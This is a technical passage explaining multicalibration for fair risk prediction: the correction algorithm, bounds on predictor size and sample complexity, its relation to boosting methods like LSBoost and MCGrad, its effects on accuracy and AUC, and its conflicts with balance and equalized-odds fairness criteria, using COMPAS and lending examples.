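| 2. B at 0.6: add 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0350 |
| 3. B at 0.5: add 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0325 |
| 4. Everyone at 0.5: subtract 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0100 |
| 5. Everyone at 0.6: subtract 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0050 |
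| 6. A at 0.5: subtract 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0025 |
| 7. B at 0.5: add 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first correction raises the predictions for A to the group's average of 0.6. This is right for A as a whole, but it moves the predictions for people who are only in A further from their average of 0.4. Corrections 5 and 6 lower those predictions again.

Correction 5 also makes a correct prediction wrong. After correction 3, the prediction is 0.6 both for people only in B, where it is correct, and for people only in A, where it is 0.2 too high. The correct predictions for the two cells average 0.5, so the algorithm lowers both to 0.5. The squared gap rises from 0 to 0.01 in the B cell but falls from 0.04 to 0.01 in the A cell, so the total still falls. Correction 7 then fixes the new error. Each of these corrections covers at least a quarter of the population and closes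 a gap of at least 0.1, so each lowers the squared distance by at least 0.0025. That distance starts at 0.05 and cannot fall below zero, so at most 20 such corrections are possible.

The final predictions match the cell averages, but they may still be far from p*. Suppose 80 percent of the people in both groups have p* = 1 and the other 20 percent have p* = 0, while everyone else's p* equals their cell's average. The algorithm makes the same seven corrections, because none of its groups separates the two kinds of people in that cell. The squared distance to p* starts at 0.09, falls by the same amounts as before and stops at 0.04.

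The algorithm can also miss differences between cells. If the averages were 0.4 for neither, 0.6 for A only, 0.6 for B only and 0.4 for both, then A, B and the whole population would each average 0.5. A constant prediction of 0.5 would pass every check, and the algorithm would stop without making any corrections. Adding the overlap of A and B to C would reveal the error, because people in the overlap average 0.4.

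### Why the predictor can be simpler than the truth

The list of corrections is a program for making predictions. For a new patient, we start with a prediction of 1/2 and go through the list in order. At each entry, if the patient belongs to the group and the current prediction lies in the interval, we add the recorded shift. After the last entry, we replace the result with the average recorded for its interval.

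Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn this into a theorem about circuits. Suppose a circuit of size s can recognize membership in each group in C, and each group holds at least a share γ of the population. Then for any p* whatsoever, some α-multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\alpha^4\gamma}\right).$$

Each correction needs one copy of a group's circuit, plus a few gates to check the interval and add the shift. If λ is set in proportion to α, the bound on the number of corrections becomes O(1/(α⁴γ)). The more precise version of the theorem replaces s with s + b, where b is the number of bits used to store each prediction.

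The complexity of p* doesn't appear in the bound. With 300 yes-or-no features there are about 10⁹⁰ possible patients, and p* could assign each of them an unrelated probability, which would make it far too large to write down. But if C consists of groups defined by four attributes, a small circuit can recognize each group, and the bound is the same as it would be for a very simple p*. The predictor can be simple even when p* is not, because it only has to match p* on average over sets defined by a group and a predicted value. The bound does grow as the required accuracy increases, and halving α multiplies it by 16.

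### Why the sample can't simply be reused

If the list of groups is fixed before the data arrive, a single sample can give accurate averages for every group at once. This is enough for the simpler algorithm, which shifts the predictions for whole groups on that list.

The multicalibration algorithm checks intersections of groups with predicted values, and those values depend on its earlier corrections. If those corrections fit noise in the sample, the noise helps determine which sets the algorithm checks next. As an extreme example, suppose every patient's true risk of sepsis is p* = 1/2, but after many small corrections, every sampled patient who developed sepsis has a prediction of 0.51 and every other sampled patient has 0.49. The average outcome in the sample is then 1 for patients at 0.51 and 0 for those at 0.49. Correcting these apparent gaps would push the predictions to 1 and 0, although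 a new patient with either prediction would still have a risk of 1/2.

One safe solution is to collect a fresh sample for every correction. With λ = α, this takes on the order of log|C|/(α⁸γ²) labeled examples in total, where |C| is the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the number of examples with a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual. A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Earlier work had shown that this property also prevents overfitting. If the answers to past questions hardly depend on any one person in the sample, later questions can't be closely tailored to that sample, so its averages stay close to those of the population.

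To use the data sparingly, the algorithm submits its current average prediction on an intersection as a guess. If the guess is close enough, the reply is a check mark. Otherwise the algorithm receives a noisy estimate of the true average. It may need an enormous number of checks, but it receives a numerical estimate only when it makes a correction, and the proof of termination limits how often that happens. The required sample grows with the square root of the number of numerical estimates, but only logarithmically with the number of checks. The total comes to

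$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2}}\right)$$

labeled examples. With α = γ = 0.1, this is about 1,000 times fewer than with fresh samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It is still about 100 times more than the algorithm would need if it knew all its questions in advance. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the 2017 guarantee amounts to roughly ε⁻⁷ examples for a multicalibration error of ε, and later methods need far fewer.

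*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) instead fixes a class of predictors in advance and analyzes how large a sample must be for every predictor in the class to have nearly the same calibration error in the sample as in the population. With a sample that large, the two errors are close however the learner chooses its predictor from the class, even if it reuses the data at every step. The learner still has to find a predictor whose calibration error in the sample is small.

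### The same procedure as boosting

Boosting is a family of methods that build an accurate predictor from many weak ones, each only slightly better than a constant guess. The most common form fits each new weak predictor to the errors left by the earlier ones. The correction algorithm works this way. Each weak predictor is a group restricted to one interval of predictions, and the shift is its weight.

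Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) made the connection exact in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. They consider a class H of functions that is unchanged when its members are rescaled or shifted by a constant, such as linear functions or regression trees. A predictor is multicalibrated on H if and only if, within each of its level sets, no function in H has a lower squared error than the predicted value. Multicalibration fails when some h in H satisfies E[h(X)(Y − v) | p(X) = v] = a > 0. Replacing the prediction v on that level set with v + (a/E[h²])·h(X) then lowers the squared error there by a²/E[h²], where E[h²] is also averaged over the level set. This is the earlier calculation with a general function in place of a group.

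This leads to an algorithm called LSBoost. In each round, it runs an ordinary least-squares regression on each level set separately, replaces the predictions there with the fitted values, and rounds them to a grid. It stops when a round doesn't lower the squared error enough. Suppose the functions in H take values between −1 and 1, and let α now be the permitted average of the squared gaps over level sets. If the predictor isn't yet multicalibrated to within α, the regressions lower the squared error by more than α. Rounding to a grid of width α/2 raises the error by at most α/2, so each round lowers it by at least α/2 overall, and LSBoost stops within 2/α rounds.

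In the four-cell example, LSBoost can replace all seven corrections with one regression. Each cell's average is 0.2, plus 0.2 if its members are in A and plus 0.4 if they are in B, so a linear regression on membership in A and B recovers the averages in the first round. But linear regression fails when the averages are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, because the best linear fit is then the constant 0.5, and LSBoost stops at that prediction.

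Globus-Harris and colleagues show that this kind of failure is the only obstacle to finding p*. Their weak learning condition requires that on any part of the population where p* has a lower squared error than the best constant, some function in H also beats that constant. Every predictor that is multicalibrated on H has the lowest possible squared error if and only if H meets this condition. Adding more functions to H doesn't necessarily help. A constant predictor remains approximately multicalibrated on even a very large collection of randomly chosen groups, because random groups have almost the same average outcome as the whole population.

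Software for large datasets often uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of production models. Users choose features but don't have to list groups. The trees also receive the current prediction as a feature, so a tree can pick out the intersection of a group and a range of predictions, such as people over 65 whose current prediction is above 0.3. Each round trains a full set of trees and produces new predictions, which have new level sets, so one round is generally not enough.

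The 2017 proof doesn't directly cover this method, because each round fits trees to many intersections at once and uses the current prediction, which keeps changing, as a feature. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the method converges on the training data, using a similar argument. If the trees in each round fit nearly as well as possible and the steps are small enough, each round lowers the training loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared change in the predictions. The total decrease in loss is limited, so after T rounds the smallest change in any round is at most a constant times 1/√T. The multicalibration error on the training data is at most proportional to that change, plus a remainder due to imperfect fitting. For squared error, the changes shrink by a constant factor each round if the weak predictors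 respond smoothly to the current prediction. Decision trees don't respond smoothly, because their output jumps at each split, but the changes still shrank at a roughly constant rate in most of the experiments.

Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that the predictions of such procedures approach the best predictor reachable by adding weighted sums of the auditing functions to the starting predictor. This holds if each round finds a correction at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one available, under some further conditions on the loss and the step sizes. The limit is calibrated against all these weighted sums, which can form a much richer class than the functions the algorithm searches. Sums of small trees, for example, can approximate very complicated functions. With a fixed list of groups and no sorting by predicted value, the procedure can add only weighted sums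 of the group indicators, which is why the groups A and B alone can't improve on 0.5 in the example where linear regression fails.

Running the procedure to its limit is usually a mistake, however, because every round reuses the same data. Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five regression datasets. The multicalibration error kept falling on the training data, but on held-out data it typically fell at first and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. Held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 records, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. MCGrad therefore sets aside part of the data and stops before the loss on that part begins to rise. If the first round increases that loss, MCGrad keeps the original predictor.

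MCGrad also limits how its trees adjust extreme predictions. Among people with very low predictions, a small sample may contain no positive outcomes, and a tree could then reduce its training loss by lowering their predictions almost to zero. To guard against this, Tax and colleagues require a minimum total of p(1 − p) over the records in each branch of a tree, where p is the prediction for a record. Since p(1 − p) is close to zero for extreme predictions, a branch needs many more records there before the algorithm may adjust it separately. Requiring a minimum number of records wouldn't prevent the problem, because even a fairly large branch may contain no positive outcomes when the true probability is small.

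## Does multicalibration cost accuracy?

Every correction in the 2017 algorithm lowers the squared error, so a multicalibrated predictor should be about as accurate as the one the algorithm started from, or better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect and conclude that multicalibration reduces accuracy by essentially nothing. But the theorem applies when the learner can use any kind of model, accuracy is measured by squared error, and there is enough data on every group.

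### The accuracy theorem

Take any set of predictors H, and let h* be the member of H with the smallest average squared distance from p*. For any class of groups C and any tolerance α, there is a predictor p that is α-multicalibrated on C and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(p(X)-p^*(X))^2] < \mathbb{E}[(h^*(X)-p^*(X))^2] + 6\alpha.$$

H could be a single neural network that predicts well but is badly calibrated. By the theorem, we can then multicalibrate the network after training and lose little accuracy. H could also be all the predictors that circuits of a given size can compute. Some multicalibrated predictor is then nearly as accurate as the best of them.

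The theorem is useful because it limits the size of p as well as showing that p exists. If the predictors in H need no larger circuits than the groups in C do, the bound on the size of p's circuit is the same as for multicalibration alone. Existence alone is unsurprising, because the true conditional probability p* is perfectly multicalibrated on every C. In any group, the people with p* = v have an average outcome of v. Any predictor close to p* is nearly multicalibrated too, since its multicalibration error is at most the average of |p(X) − p*(X)|. But p* may be far too complicated to learn.

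The proof adds the level sets of the predictors in H to the groups on which p must be calibrated. Suppose p is exactly calibrated on the level sets of one predictor h, and consider the people who get v from h and u from p. Their average p* is u, so the middle term of

$$(v-p^*)^2 = (v-u)^2 + 2(v-u)(u-p^*) + (u-p^*)^2$$

averages to zero. Averaging the rest over the whole population gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-p^*)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p-h)^2].$$

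The gain in accuracy equals the average squared change in the predictions. If post-processing moves every prediction by 0.1, the squared error falls by 0.01, so a large change is always an improvement. When calibration is only approximate and the algorithm sorts predictions into intervals of width λ, the gain is at least E[(p − h)²] − (4α + λ). Setting λ = α makes the subtracted term 5α, and ignoring level sets of h that are too small to check adds another α, for a total of 6α. The inequality also holds within each level set of h, so predictions can't get much worse for patients to whom h assigns a high risk while improving for those to whom it assigns a low one.

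The 6α bound is loose. At α = 0.1, it allows the squared error to rise by 0.6, although predicting 1/2 for everyone has a squared error of at most 0.25 relative to p*. The bound is informative only when α is well below 0.04. A learner can do better by starting the correction algorithm from h instead of 1/2. Then, if the averages are exact, only the final rounding can raise the squared error.

### A multicalibrated predictor can still be coarse

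The theorem guarantees that an accurate multicalibrated predictor exists, but other multicalibrated predictors may be much less accurate. A finer split of the squared error, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) derive in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, shows where they can fall short. Let r(X) be the average outcome in the level set to which a person belongs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(r-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

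The calibration term is zero for a calibrated predictor. The grouping term is the average variance of p* within level sets, so it measures the error from giving the same prediction to people with different values of p*. No predictor that uses the same features can lower the irreducible term. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that every error measure in a certain family splits into a calibration term and a refinement term, which here is the grouping term plus the irreducible term.

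Ordinary recalibration can reduce only the calibration term, because people who shared a prediction before still share one afterwards. Multicalibration can also reduce the grouping term. The earlier predictor for groups A and B was calibrated overall but off by 0.1 at both levels in each group. If everyone with the same group and prediction has the same p*, its squared error of 0.21 consists of an irreducible 0.20 and 0.01 from grouping, which multicalibration on A and B removes.

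However, multicalibration removes only the differences that can be detected using the groups in C. Suppose patients have 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of them, and the outcome is 1 for patients with an odd number of features and 0 for the rest. A group defined by the values of four features leaves the other 16 free, so exactly half its members have an odd number. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on all 77,520 such groups. Its squared error is 0.25, all of it from grouping, while p* has an error of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if H contains a predictor that counts the features correctly, the proof adds that predictor's level sets to the groups, and calibration on them forces every prediction to be right.

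Auditing with a richer class can rule out such coarse predictors. If a predictor is multicalibrated on a class such as regression trees, applying the result of Globus-Harris and colleagues to every level set shows that the predictor is at least as accurate over the whole population as the best function in the class. In *Scaffolding Sets*, Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues (2021) sought a stronger guarantee. They wanted a small collection of sets on which multicalibration would force the predictions to be correct. The level sets of p* would suffice. People with p* = u have an average outcome of u whatever predictions they receive, so calibration on that set requires predicting u for all of them. But finding these sets is close to learning p*. Burhanpurkar and colleagues based their approach on the folk wisdom that the intermediate layers of a neural network learn a useful representation of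 the data.

### When accuracy can fall

The correction algorithm may produce a different kind of model from the one it started with. Suppose a hospital wants a score that adds the same number of points for each risk factor, so that doctors can check it by hand. Equal numbers of patients have zero, one and two risk factors, and their true probabilities of sepsis are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Predictor | No risk factors | One | Two | Squared distance from p* |
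|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate linear score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Only calibrated linear score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Most accurate linear score, recalibrated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

A linear score that isn't constant gives three different predictions, so to be calibrated it would have to equal 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which don't lie on a line. If the hospital requires both linearity and exact calibration, it must use the constant, which is four times as far from p*. Recalibration removes the error, but the result is no longer linear. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note that the most accurate logistic regression model need not be calibrated either. They suggest that accuracy and calibration can conflict for simpler models, which may be easier to interpret.

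The effect on accuracy also depends on the measure used. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues remark that much of their analysis would work with any of the Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures that includes squared distance. But multicalibration can change measures of ranking, such as the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random person with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random person without it, with ties counted as half. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties, if it never reverses the order of two predictions. Multicalibration can reverse the order because it moves different groups' predictions by different amounts, and its rounding creates ties.

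For example, suppose half of all borrowers will repay, and a lender's predictor gives 0.52 to those who will and 0.51 to those who won't. Its AUC is a perfect 1. Let C contain only the whole population, with α = λ = 0.1. All the predictions fall in one interval, and their average of 0.515 is close enough to the average outcome of 0.5 that the 2017 algorithm makes no correction. Its final step then gives everyone 0.515. The squared error rises by only 0.005, but the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than chance. A lender with money for half the applicants can no longer use the predictions to pick the ones who will repay.

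Even when squared error is the right measure, a correction helps only if the estimated average is closer to the truth than the old prediction was. The average of n new outcomes from people whose true average is 1/2 is typically off by 1/(2√n). So with 25 outcomes, the correction does harm on average unless the original prediction was off by more than 0.1, and with 2,500 the threshold is 0.01. Correcting small groups is therefore risky, especially when checking a large class of groups, because there are many chances to mistake noise for a violation.

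The theorem compares p with predictors that are already given, so it also doesn't account for the effect of setting data aside. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that post-processing uses data that could have been used to train the original predictor. Post-processing is worthwhile only if it helps more than that extra training would have.

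### When training alone is enough

If every violation of multicalibration reveals a way to lower the squared error, then a predictor that training can't improve should already be multicalibrated. To make this precise, let c be an auditor that takes a person's features and prediction and returns a number between −1 and 1, and let

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[\,c(X,p(X))\,(Y-p(X))\,].$$

Adding βc to the predictions and clipping the results to [0, 1] lowers the squared error by at least β². The argument works only if the corrected predictor is in the class from which training chooses, and the linear scores fail because it isn't.

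A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For ordinary calibration, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictor is nearly calibrated, in a smoothed sense, if and only if no adjustment from a family of smooth functions of the prediction alone lowers such a loss by much. Well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition, which could explain why many are calibrated without special treatment.

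Multicalibration requires room for corrections that depend on the features as well. In their work on large neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues show that these networks usually have it. Their auditors are all networks with k nodes. For any k and any α > 0, the following holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n. If an n-node network has a squared error within ε of the lowest possible for its size, then

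$$|\beta| \le \sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$$

for every auditor. The network may still be far from p*.

In the proof, the corrected predictor is a network of n + k + 2 nodes: n for the original network, k for the auditor and 2 for the cut-offs at 0 and 1. If β² is larger than α + ε, the best network of that size must have an error more than α below that of the best n-node network. This can't happen often, because the lowest possible error starts at no more than 1 and never rises as networks grow. Among sizes spaced k + 2 apart, at most 1/α can be followed by such a drop. There are k + 2 of these sequences, which gives the bound of (k + 2)/α.

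Guaranteeing violations of at most 0.01 against auditors with 98 nodes requires an α of 0.0001 even if training is perfect, and the theorem then allows up to a million exceptions, or unlucky sizes. If someone picks a size at random from the first 100 million, the chance of an unlucky one is at most 1 percent. Adding a penalty of αn/(k + 2) to the squared error and choosing the size during training avoids the exceptions. At the minimum, another k + 2 nodes would raise the penalty by α, so they can't lower the squared error by more than α (apart from the training error ε).

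Błasiok and colleagues could not show that neural networks have this many unlucky sizes, but they proved a matching result for predictors limited to n features. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of m yes-or-no features. If a predictor uses at most m − k of them, the majority vote of k unused features still correlates with its errors, so the predictor fails even multiaccuracy. A better theorem for neural networks would have to use some property beyond their ability to absorb corrections.

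The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train real networks. It also doesn't specify how to choose k. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness.

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, give a condition for low multicalibration error that practitioners can check. They fit a sum of small decision trees to an existing predictor's errors, where each tree splits once on the original prediction and once on group membership. As with MCGrad, one fit may not be enough. If repeating the fit would lower the squared error by at most a, and rounding the predictions raises it by b, the multicalibration error after rounding is at most √(a + b). With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.0003, the bound is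 0.02. In their experiments, a second fit brought almost no improvement on any dataset.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyze the case where the fits continue, as in MCGrad. If the class can add any multiple of an auditor to the current prediction, the final predictor is multiaccurate. If it can also confine that change to an interval of predictions, the final predictor is multicalibrated after a single rounding at the end. This avoids rounding in every round, but the method doesn't necessarily need fewer examples than standard boosting because the richer class takes more data to learn.

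## Does multicalibration conflict with other definitions of fairness?

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, had given high-risk ratings to black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, and other critics replied that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, and showed that the second made the first unavoidable.

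### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reduced the dispute over fair risk scores to three conditions. The first is calibration within each group. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who turn out to have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who turn out not to have it. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the outcome.

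For the proof, let μ be a group's base rate, x the average score of members with the outcome, and y the average score of members without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to μ, so

$$\mu = \mu x + (1-\mu)\,y = y + \mu\,(x-y).$$

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so the equation must hold for two different values of μ. The right side is a straight line in μ, and it can equal μ at two points only if y = 0 and x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must get a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0.

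In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose calibrated scores average 0.6 among reoffenders of each race. The equation then gives average scores of 0.42 for black defendants who didn't reoffend and 0.26 for white defendants who didn't. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

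Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no ratings. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. Counting the people rated high risk in two ways gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

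If the positive predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3 for both races, the two base rates imply false positive rates of 49 and 30 percent.

A calibrated score doesn't necessarily have equal PPVs across groups at a given cutoff, because the PPV also depends on how the scores above the cutoff are distributed. The two theorems therefore don't rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates at one cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when such scores exist and found some for COMPAS. But equalizing error rates can make scores much less informative. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, lowered the false positive rate for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them their average risk, which keeps the scores calibrated. When the rates were equal, the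 AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

Multicalibration has the same conflict whenever C contains two groups with different base rates. The proof uses calibration only to show that each group's average score equals its base rate. Multiaccuracy guarantees this too, so it also conflicts with balance. The true conditional probability p* is multicalibrated on every C, so it violates balance unless the features determine the outcome. Multiaccuracy also rules out statistical parity, meaning equal average scores across groups, because those averages must match the unequal base rates.

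### Rain in two cities

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond that p* is the right standard, and that a condition that p* violates can be a poor test of discrimination. In their example, an algorithm predicts the chance of rain on ten winter days a year ahead, giving 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly be better, but they violate balance, because A's dry days had a forecast of 0.8 and B's had 0.2. The mayor of A could complain that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's and that the pessimistic forecast hurt tourism.

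Nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny. Since the days within each city looked alike, a forecaster could have balanced the forecasts only by giving both cities the same average chance of rain, which would have been wrong for at least one of them. Balance groups cases by outcomes that are known only later, so it has the same weakness as an audit that uses groups chosen in hindsight.

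Their second example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks shouldn't lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers just to equalize error rates, but it also shouldn't base them on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to look for other predictive features in both populations, even if the false positive rate stays higher among Ashkenazi customers.

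Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar case about decisions. They suppose that society is willing to detain four defendants to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. To equalize false positive rates in Broward County with the least harm to society, courts would have to replace this cutoff with 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for black defendants. They would then jail some white defendants whose risk is below 25 percent and release some black defendants whose risk is above it. The crimes committed by those released would mostly harm their own communities.

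They add that a group's false positive rate, the share of its non-reoffenders who are detained, can fall while the group's treatment gets worse. If prosecutors start charging many black people with minor drug offenses and courts release them before trial, the number of black defendants who don't reoffend grows but the number of them in detention doesn't, so the rate falls.

### The case for correction

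Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires a prediction to be independent of group membership among people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means the false positive rate and the false negative rate must each be the same in every group. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the favorable outcome. In lending, for example, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group. Unlike statistical parity, both conditions permit a perfect predictor even when base rates differ between groups.

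One argument for equalized odds is about incentives. A lender can achieve equalized odds by choosing a separate cutoff for each group, sometimes at random between two values. But this limits the rule's accuracy for every group to what the score allows for the group it predicts worst. Poor predictions for one group therefore hurt the lender, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that unequal error rates don't necessarily indicate worse information. Before they degraded the scores, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, even though the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

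The other argument is that an accurate forecast can perpetuate past injustice. Suppose repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is poorer. Wealth is then the best score, but it fails equalized odds, and meeting that criterion requires adjusting the score in favor of the poorer group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". Defenders of balance can therefore tell critics that the departure from p* is intentional. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that preferential treatment may be right where a group earns less because of historical discrimination.

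We can't tell which of these cases we are in from statistics alone. Hardt and colleagues construct a second population in which the best score combines a person's own record with extra points for belonging to the favored group, which looks like profiling. The joint distribution of group, outcome and score is the same as in the wealth example, so no test that uses only these three quantities, including tests of calibration and balance, can tell the two populations apart. We also need to know what the features mean and how they affect the outcome.

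The right definition of fairness also depends on how the prediction is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against one cutoff. Separating forecasts from decisions eases much of the conflict. The rain and Tay-Sachs examples are strong arguments against distorting a forecast, but they don't show that every decision based on an accurate forecast is fair.

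### Balanced errors on many groups

Requiring equal error rates across only a few large groups has the same weakness as requiring calibration on only those groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and, independently, by sex, with a classifier that selects exactly the black men and the white women. It selects half of each sex and half of each race. If the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to race and sex, the false positive rate is 50 percent for men, women, black people and white people, but 100 percent for black men and zero for black women.

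Kearns and colleagues' remedy, developed independently of multicalibration, is to require statistical parity or equal false positive rates on every group that a simple function of the protected attributes can define. Training becomes a game in which a Learner chooses classifiers and an Auditor looks for the group with the worst violation. In an experiment on crime data from US communities, they used every group that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. They found classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates on these groups and useful accuracy.

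Kearns and colleagues describe multicalibration as the calibration counterpart of their conditions. In the coin-flip example, multicalibration would also remove any basis for the selection, because a predictor calibrated on all four combinations of race and sex must predict 1/2 for everyone. However, the two approaches behave differently as groups are added. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with university admissions, where the strongest students from one population apply to engineering and the strongest from another apply to business. Even if p* is balanced between the two populations overall, enforcing balance within each program would be unfair to qualified applicants from both.

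Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes only, which excludes this case, but combinations of protected attributes can also have different base rates. Under balance, each such combination can add a condition that p* violates. Under multicalibration, adding groups to C never adds such a condition, which is why multicalibration is compatible with the accuracy theorem and balance in general is not.

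### What multicalibration can't repair

Multicalibration checks predictions against recorded outcomes, so it can't detect errors in the records. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the data usually show only who was arrested again. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) analyzes a case in which a fraction γ of one group's offenses goes unrecorded. At every score, the observed rate in that group is 1 − γ times the true rate. If the police miss a fifth of the group's reoffenses, a score of 0.4 that is perfectly calibrated to arrests corresponds to a true risk of 0.5. Calibrating more carefully, or on more groups, makes the scores match the arrest rates more closely but doesn't correct this error.

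Corbett-Davies and Goel consider biased outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They mainly advise choosing a better outcome to predict. Arrests for violent crime seem less biased than drug arrests, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. Loan default is better still, because the lender directly observes the event it wants to predict.

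Biased records also provide one of the best arguments for balanced error rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies training data in which some members of a group are missing and some outcomes are wrong. If the bias stays within certain limits, minimizing error on these data under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the classifier that is best for the true outcomes. The constraint can therefore correct bias that a multicalibrated predictor would learn. Outside those limits, the same procedure may accept or reject everyone, so using it safely requires knowing roughly how the data are biased.

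Errors in the features are easier to handle. If black drug sellers are more likely to be arrested than white ones, past arrests overstate their risk, but a model that takes race into account can learn to give those arrests less weight, provided the outcomes are accurate. Calibration by race requires the model to correct at least the average error for each race at each score. The same applies to sex. COMPAS doesn't use sex, and in Broward County women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. Adding women and men to C would expose this error. The law may restrict such corrections. In US consumer lending, for example, it forbids using race directly in a decision, although a lender may use race when designing and auditing the procedure.

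When the data lack the features that distinguish qualified people from others, no choice of C helps, and the remedy is to collect more information. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) shows that refining a calibrated predictor, by adding new distinctions while keeping the old ones, improves several fairness quantities at once, whatever share of people is selected. This applies even when the eventual goal is some form of parity.

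Multicalibration guarantees nothing for groups that are absent from C or below the minimum size. Adding the absent groups to C can solve the first problem, but only more data can solve the second. Small groups are also a problem for other fairness criteria. In one test on COMPAS data, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found that the largest gap in error rates between groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records reduced the gap to 0.296, although those groups contained only 8 of the 1,235 records. Multicalibration's guarantee also covers only the population that was sampled. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System using data on 452 defendants from Ohio, and courts across the United States now use it. Even if the system were multicalibrated on the Ohio sample,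 its predictions could be miscalibrated in other states.

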